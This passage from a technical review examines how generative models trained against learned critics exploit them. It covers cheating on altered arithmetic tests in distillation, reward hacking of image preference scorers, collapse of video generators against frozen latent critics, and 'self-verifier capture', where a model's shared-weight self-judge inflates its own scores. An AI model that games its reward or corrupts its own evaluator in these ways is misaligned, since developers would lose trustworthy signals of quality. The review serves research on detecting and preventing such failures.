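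The arithmetic task with the altered tests shows how this could happen. The language model that wrote the examples cheated in 10% of them. By the formula for an ideal GAN discriminator, if 90% of a policy's passing answers cheat, a cheating answer scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 0.1, and an honest one scores 0.9, so the discriminator strongly penalizes cheating. But if only 1% of the policy's passing answers cheat, a cheating answer scores 0.91 and an honest one about 0.48. An ideal discriminator would therefore push the policy's cheating rate back up towards 10%. In Damani and colleagues' run the rate stayed near 1%, so their discriminator did not behave this way, but a long enough run might give a different result.

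A discriminator may also detect differences that don't matter to a reader. In Ma and colleagues' run with stored answers, the discriminator still preferred the teacher's answer in about 90% of new pairs on average. Yet one of their AI judges gave the same kind of student a score of 49.9, almost level with the reference answers. The discriminator could easily tell the student from its teacher by features that hardly affected this judge's ratings.

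The gap between resemblance and quality is widest in difficult mathematics. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the teacher and tested it on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. GAD raised its accuracy from 24.17% to only 27.52%. Having the teacher score the student's answers directly raised it to 61.56%, and the paper's own method, in which the teacher wrote and applied rubrics, raised it to 65.02%. Most of the gain over GAD came from using the teacher's judgement rather than from adding rubrics. That judgement requires calls to the teacher throughout training, whereas GAD reuses answers collected beforehand.

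Hong and colleagues also tested whether a teacher's own probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones, using an open 30-billion-parameter teacher whose probabilities are available. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the teacher gave the correct answer the higher probability only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. Rubric scores ranked the correct answer higher 90% of the time. Hong and colleagues suggest that the teacher gives higher probability to fluent reasoning with errors than to correct reasoning in an unfamiliar style. An ideal GAD discriminator subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's, so one of the two terms in its score would be unreliable in the same way, though this result does not directly measure the discriminator's accuracy.

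RARO's better results in mathematics may come from its critic working through a problem before choosing an answer. When Cai and colleagues removed the critic's written reasoning, the critic rated every comparison a tie, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, almost the same as after supervised fine-tuning. A reasoning critic can work out why the expert's answer is right, but its reward still depends on choosing that answer, so it would get no reward for noticing an error in it and preferring the policy's correct answer.

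## Learned rewards for image and video generators

The gradient of a critic's score can train an image or video generator directly, as in GANs. Developers now also train generators this way with reward models learned from human preferences, some of which score the generator's internal representation instead of a finished picture. If such a critic is frozen, it can fail within a few dozen updates.

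### Preference scores for images

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are reward models trained on people's choices between generated pictures. According to *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), generators trained against preference scores tend to settle into recurring styles, colours and templates. Rewards that check for specific content, such as the right objects, usually do more damage, and backgrounds can become simpler or disappear early in training. Combining several rewards delays these problems, but the paper still recommends early stopping because generators can come to rely mainly on these shortcuts in a long run.

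*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that combining rewards only partly reduces reward hacking. Many reward models gave high scores to images with visible artifacts, so their errors overlapped. The paper adds a small reward model trained on a curated set of examples to penalise artifacts.

An adversarial reward updates the critic as the generator trains. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 using GRPO with PickScore as the reward, and compared the average scores of its images and a set of reference images. Whenever the generated images scored higher, they treated this as a sign of reward hacking and trained PickScore's last two vision layers to prefer the references.

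With adversarial training, the generator reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 it reached against a frozen PickScore. But experts preferred the images from adversarial training for quality in 70% of comparisons. Updating PickScore did not remove all of its bias, since the experts still found these images lower in quality than the original model's, though more attractive.

In another version, Mao and colleagues put a small trainable scoring layer on DINO, a vision model trained on images without human labels. They updated this layer ten times for each generator update. Experts found the resulting images more attractive than the original model's in 72.4% of comparisons, and this time quality also improved. However, the reference images came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so the critic learned to measure resemblance to that model's output, much as a discriminator does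 in distillation.

### Scoring latents instead of pixels

For most image and video generators, an encoder compresses each training image or video into a smaller array of numbers, called latents. The generator learns to produce latents by removing noise over many steps, and a decoder converts the finished latents into pixels. A clip of 81 frames at 832 by 480 pixels has about 97 million colour values, so decoding every training sample is slow, and passing gradients back through the decoder takes a lot of memory.

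A latent reward model scores latents without decoding them into images. *DOLLAR* (2024) trained small networks to predict, from latents, the scores that HPSv2 and PickScore would give the decoded images. The predictions converged within 2,000 to 3,000 iterations. However, a network trained to imitate another critic also learns that critic's errors.

Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, built their critic from a video generator, which can already process noisy latents. They took its first eight layers, added a small network that outputs a score, and trained both on videos that annotators had labeled as having good or bad motion. They mixed the latents with a random amount of noise but kept the labels, so the critic also learned to score unfinished videos. Its accuracy on motion was 85.5%, compared with 78.8% for a small network that used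 the generator's unmodified features.

To train the generator, Mi and colleagues started from pure noise, removed part of it, and tracked gradients through only the last denoising step they ran. The critic scored the partly denoised result, and the gradient showed how to change the generator's parameters to raise the score. Training ran at least 1.4 times faster than with a critic that scores decoded video. They could also apply the reward to the early denoising steps, when the motion takes shape. To limit overoptimisation, they alternated these updates with ordinary training on real videos.

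### Why direct gradients break a frozen critic

With GRPO, a policy can exploit a critic's error only after it happens to produce an output that benefits from the error. A direct gradient leads the policy to such outputs without trial and error. Suppose that a score depends on 100,000 latent values and changes by 0.001 when any one of them changes by 1. Moving each value up or down by 0.01 at random typically changes the score by about 0.003. Moving each value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score increases it by 1, even though no single change is noticeable.

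Su, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *CORE* why latents make this worse. The critic reads them directly, without a decoder. The gradient also has a short path, through one denoising step and layers the critic shares with the generator. People are slow to notice the damage because nobody decodes or looks at the intermediate latents.

One test used Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, an open video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. The critic read features from the generator's eighth layer and picked the preferred video in 76.4% of held-out pairs. The generator was then trained to raise the frozen critic's score, which ranges from 0 to 1. With no other constraint on the generator, the score reached about 0.95 within about 20 updates. The videos were blurred by about step 15, had grid-like artifacts by step 24, and had collapsed by step 100.

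Su and colleagues then added the ordinary loss for generating real videos as an anchor, which Mi and colleagues had also done, and the decline was much slower.

| Step | Critic's score | Motion | Image quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The last three columns come from VBench, a collection of automatic measures of video quality. The motion score, which is the percentage of test videos with substantial movement, fell from 68% (49 of 72 videos) to 28% (20 of 72). This loss of movement also raised subject consistency, since an object that never moves looks the same in every frame.

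By step 500, the critic was scoring generated latents higher than real ones, with averages of 0.753 and 0.554. The generated latents had also become more alike. Distances between neighbours in the critic's features fell from 1.16 times those among real videos at the start to 0.74 times by step 1,000.

The damage differed in a separate run against a fixed critic, where image quality had fallen to 60.01 by step 500 but motion had hardly changed. The motion score took 850 updates to fall below 30 with the critic on the eighth layer, but only 290 with a critic on the sixteenth.

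### Frequent updates and anchors in CoRe

CoRe, the method Su and colleagues propose, updates the critic ten times for each generator update, whereas Wasserstein GANs use five. Each critic update uses newly generated latents but changes only the small scoring network, so it takes little computation compared with generating the videos.

A critic that sees only real and generated videos can learn to tell them apart by details that don't matter to viewers. CoRe therefore adds real videos of poor quality, for example with static or unstable motion. If the critic's raw scores are s(good), s(poor) and s(gen) for a good real video, a poor real video and a generated one, it minimises

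loss = −log σ(s(good) − s(gen)) − 0.5 log σ(s(good) − s(poor)).

Both terms are Bradley-Terry losses. The second compares two real videos, so the critic cannot minimize it just by recognizing which videos look real. This term also still trains the critic to judge quality when generated videos become hard to distinguish from real ones.

Three loss terms tie the generator to real data. The first is the ordinary generation loss, which the frozen-critic run also used. The second is a relative target, which penalizes the generator only while its video scores lower than a good real video for the same prompt. If the real video scores 0.4 and the generated one 0.1, the loss is 0.3, but once the generated video scores 0.4 or above, the loss is zero. The third grows as the critic's features for the generated video move away from those for the real one.

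Updating the critic without the relative target or the feature penalty also ended in collapse, with the videos becoming nearly static as they had with a frozen critic. In these runs, the generator had to reach a fixed score of 0.9. At the higher of two learning rates, motion fell from 83.72 at step 350 to 16.67 by step 450. At the lower rate, it fell from 89.67 at step 300 to 19.44 at step 750.

These failures are hard to attribute to an outdated critic, because the critic had trained on the generator's latest output. Su and colleagues attribute them to the target score of 0.9. The updated critic scored both real and generated latents at about 0.55, so the generator could never reach the target and the reward pushed it at every step. With the relative target, the reward did not push the generator on 44% of its updates. The Dirac-GAN's unpenalised critic had a similar fault.

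Su and colleagues also compared the two targets from the same starting checkpoint. After 100 generator updates, the motion score was 56.94 with the fixed target and 69.44 with the relative one. Adding the feature penalty raised the score to between 81.9 and 84.7, depending on the penalty's strength, but lowered image quality from about 66 to 61. They explain that the penalty leads the generator to copy the camera and object movements of the real video for each prompt. Some of the extra motion therefore comes from imitation rather than from the critic.

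CoRe's overall benefit is less certain. On the full VBench test, it raised the generator's total score from 83.96 to 84.92. In the comparison of training methods, Su and colleagues report a motion score of 86.72 for CoRe. They also report that it averaged 84.05 over six measures, compared with the original model's average of 81.38. Neither of the two CoRe runs in the paper's appendix matches these figures. The runs average 81.0 and 81.4 on the six measures, which is no improvement on the original.

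The stability test was also short. According to the appendix, each version trained the generator for 100 updates after a shared warm-up, and the slower of the two runs without anchors still had a motion score of 77.78 at step 400. The comparison from a shared checkpoint is good evidence that a relative target prevents an early loss of motion, but a longer run might show a slow decline.

### Exploiting a judge and rewriting it

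CoRe's critic uses features from layers that it shares with the generator, so each generator update can also change how the critic scores a given video. Reward could then rise because the generator finds outputs that the critic overrates, or because training changes the critic so that the same outputs score higher. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these effects.

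Chen and Pan use generators that can both create images and answer questions about them. During training, the model produces latents for a prompt and then judges whether the latents match the prompt. The reward is how strongly it answers "yes". This is the visual counterpart of a self-rewarding language model, and it needs no decoder or separate critic. Chen and Pan use the term "self-verifier capture" for cases where the model's own score rises while the average score from three outside models, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward, falls.

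Training used GRPO with 12 images per prompt and treated the scores as fixed numbers, so no gradient passed through the judge. The training objective does not reward the judge for giving higher scores. But the judge and the generator share weights, so an update that changes what the model draws can change its judgements as a side effect.

The experiment tested two kinds of judge, each with shared and frozen weights. One judge assessed whether the image matched the prompt. The other added noise to the latents and measured how well the model could remove it, which is a weak measure of how well the image matches the prompt. The judge used the current weights in the shared condition and the original weights in the frozen condition. The generator trained the same set of parameters in all four cases, so any difference between shared and frozen came from the judge.

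The main experiments used Scale-RAE, a model with about 3.9 billion parameters, and were run with five random seeds. Chen and Pan tested the results on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Diversity measures how much the images for one prompt differ from each other, scaled so that the original model scores 1.

| Judge | Weights | GenEval change, in points | Diversity |
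|---|---|---|---|
| Match to prompt | frozen | −7.6 | 0.91 |
| Match to prompt | shared | −9.4 | 0.85 |
| Noise removal | frozen | −0.3 | 0.60 |
| Noise removal | shared | −0.2 | 0.56 |

The 7.6-point loss must come from the generator exploiting the judge, because the judge was frozen. The images departed from the prompt. For example, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van. The images stayed diverse, which rules out mode collapse, and they were no stranger than the original model's usual output. With the noise-removal judge, diversity fell sharply but the GenEval score hardly changed, so self-scoring does not always lead to capture.

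Chen and Pan showed that shared weights also damaged the judge. Before training, they prepared 300 prompts, each with one good and one bad set of latents. The frozen judge ranked the good set higher with probability 0.81 throughout training. For the shared judge, that probability fell from 0.81 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The drop was clear in all five seeds.

With a frozen judge, the gap between the model's own score and the outside scores was 2.31 standard deviations. Sharing the judge widened it to 6.24 but lowered the GenEval result by only a further 1.8 points. A developer who watched only the training reward would think the shared run had gone much better.

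### Refreshing a judge on its own labels

Freezing the judge keeps training from changing it, but its rankings can still become unreliable as the generator's images change. Chen and Pan compared the frozen judge's ranking of the generator's current images with the outside models' ranking. The correlation fell from 0.76 at the start of training to 0.18 by the end. The judge's accuracy on the 300 prepared prompts did not change over the same period, so tests on old examples did not reveal the decline, as with the Pong predictor.

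They then tried training the generator in five rounds of 2,000 updates and retraining the judge between rounds on the generator's current images. The judge labelled these images itself, whereas people labelled the new data in Anthropic's rounds of retraining.

Each refresh restored some agreement with the outside models, but agreement fell again within every round. The peak was lower each time, dropping from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth. As with R2M, labels that come from the critic itself can reinforce its mistakes. Chen and Pan do not report the same schedule with outside labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much better those would have worked.

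### One outside score in sixteen

The proposed fix freezes the judge partway through training and adds a small amount of outside evidence. For the first 250 updates, the judge changes along with the generator, which keeps it suited to the generator's early changes. After that, a frozen snapshot supplies the scores. Freezing the judge this way removed 89% of the gap that sharing had caused, but the outside scores still fell by 0.54 standard units, almost as much as with a judge frozen from the start.

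Once the judge is locked, the method decodes about one image in 16 and replaces its self-score with a score from the three outside models. This almost eliminated the fall in outside scores, reducing it to 0.03. The locked judge still scores the other images, now at four noise levels instead of only on the finished latents. An image then has to score well at several noise levels, which leaves fewer ways to exploit the judge.

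A controller selects which images the outside models check. To measure how far the judging has drifted, it subtracts the snapshot's score for each image from the score of a live judge, which uses the generator's current weights and no longer supplies rewards. A large positive difference means that training has inflated that image's score. When the differences are unusually large, the controller sends the three most inflated of the 12 images to the outside models. If this happens on a quarter of updates, the outside models score one image in 16. The controller also fits a line to the errors from these checks and uses it to correct the scores of the other images in the group.

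Chen and Pan repeated the tests on Show-o2, a smaller model with a different design. The GenEval scores follow, along with training times for Scale-RAE.

| Training reward | Images scored externally | Scale-RAE | Show-o2 | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | none | 49.5 | 73.0 | not applicable |
| Locked judge | none | 44.9 | 69.4 | 2.51 |
| Locked judge and outside scores | 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 75.5 | 2.64 |
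| Full method | 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 79.2 | 2.91 |
| Three outside models | all | 51.5 | 74.3 | 7.43 |
| Separate vision-language judge | all | 56.0 | 76.8 | 10.38 |

On Scale-RAE, most of the full method's advantage over simple outside checks came from scoring at several noise levels, which raised the score from 54.4 to 58.5 with checks on a fixed schedule. The controller added another 1.7 points. It helped more when checks were scarcer. When one image in 64 was checked, the score was 53.5 with the controller and 50.1 with a fixed schedule.

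Having outside models score more of the images sometimes lowered GenEval scores. Without the extra noise levels, GenEval fell from 54.4 to 53.1 when the outside models scored a quarter of the images, and to 51.5 when they scored all of them. The outside models' own scores rose most when they supplied the whole reward. These models are frozen critics too, and a generator can overoptimise against them. Having them score only a few images gives useful evidence about the judge's errors without making their scores the generator's main target.

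Chen and Pan also tried a KL penalty. Weak penalties let the outside scores fall, and strong ones prevented the generator from learning. None of the 35 runs met their criteria for both learning and maintaining the outside scores. They attribute this to the judge making errors on images that the original model already tends to produce. But these runs used the shared judge, whereas the successful run with outside checks used the locked one. A KL penalty with a locked judge would have been a fairer comparison.

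### Other models as the measure of quality

In both papers, the main evidence of true quality comes from automatic benchmarks and other learned critics. VBench can give a video a higher score for having little motion, and three preference models can share a bias. Chen and Pan's method also uses its outside models for training, so only the separate benchmarks can show whether it improves anything besides those models' scores. Su and colleagues report no human ratings for CoRe.

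Chen and Pan ran a small blind study in which three people compared pairs of Scale-RAE images for 100 prompts. Excluding ties, the raters judged the original model's images more faithful to the prompt in 67.9% of comparisons with the frozen-judge run and 74.1% of comparisons with the shared-judge run. They had no clear preference on rendering quality. These results support the finding that training made the images less faithful to the prompt without making them look obviously broken.

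In 61.1% of decided comparisons, the raters also found the full method's images more faithful than those from training with the separate vision-language judge. Across the whole study, the three outside models together agreed with the majority of raters on 75.9% of the prompts that had a clear majority. The models are therefore accurate enough to detect a large decline in faithfulness, but a generator could learn to exploit their errors.
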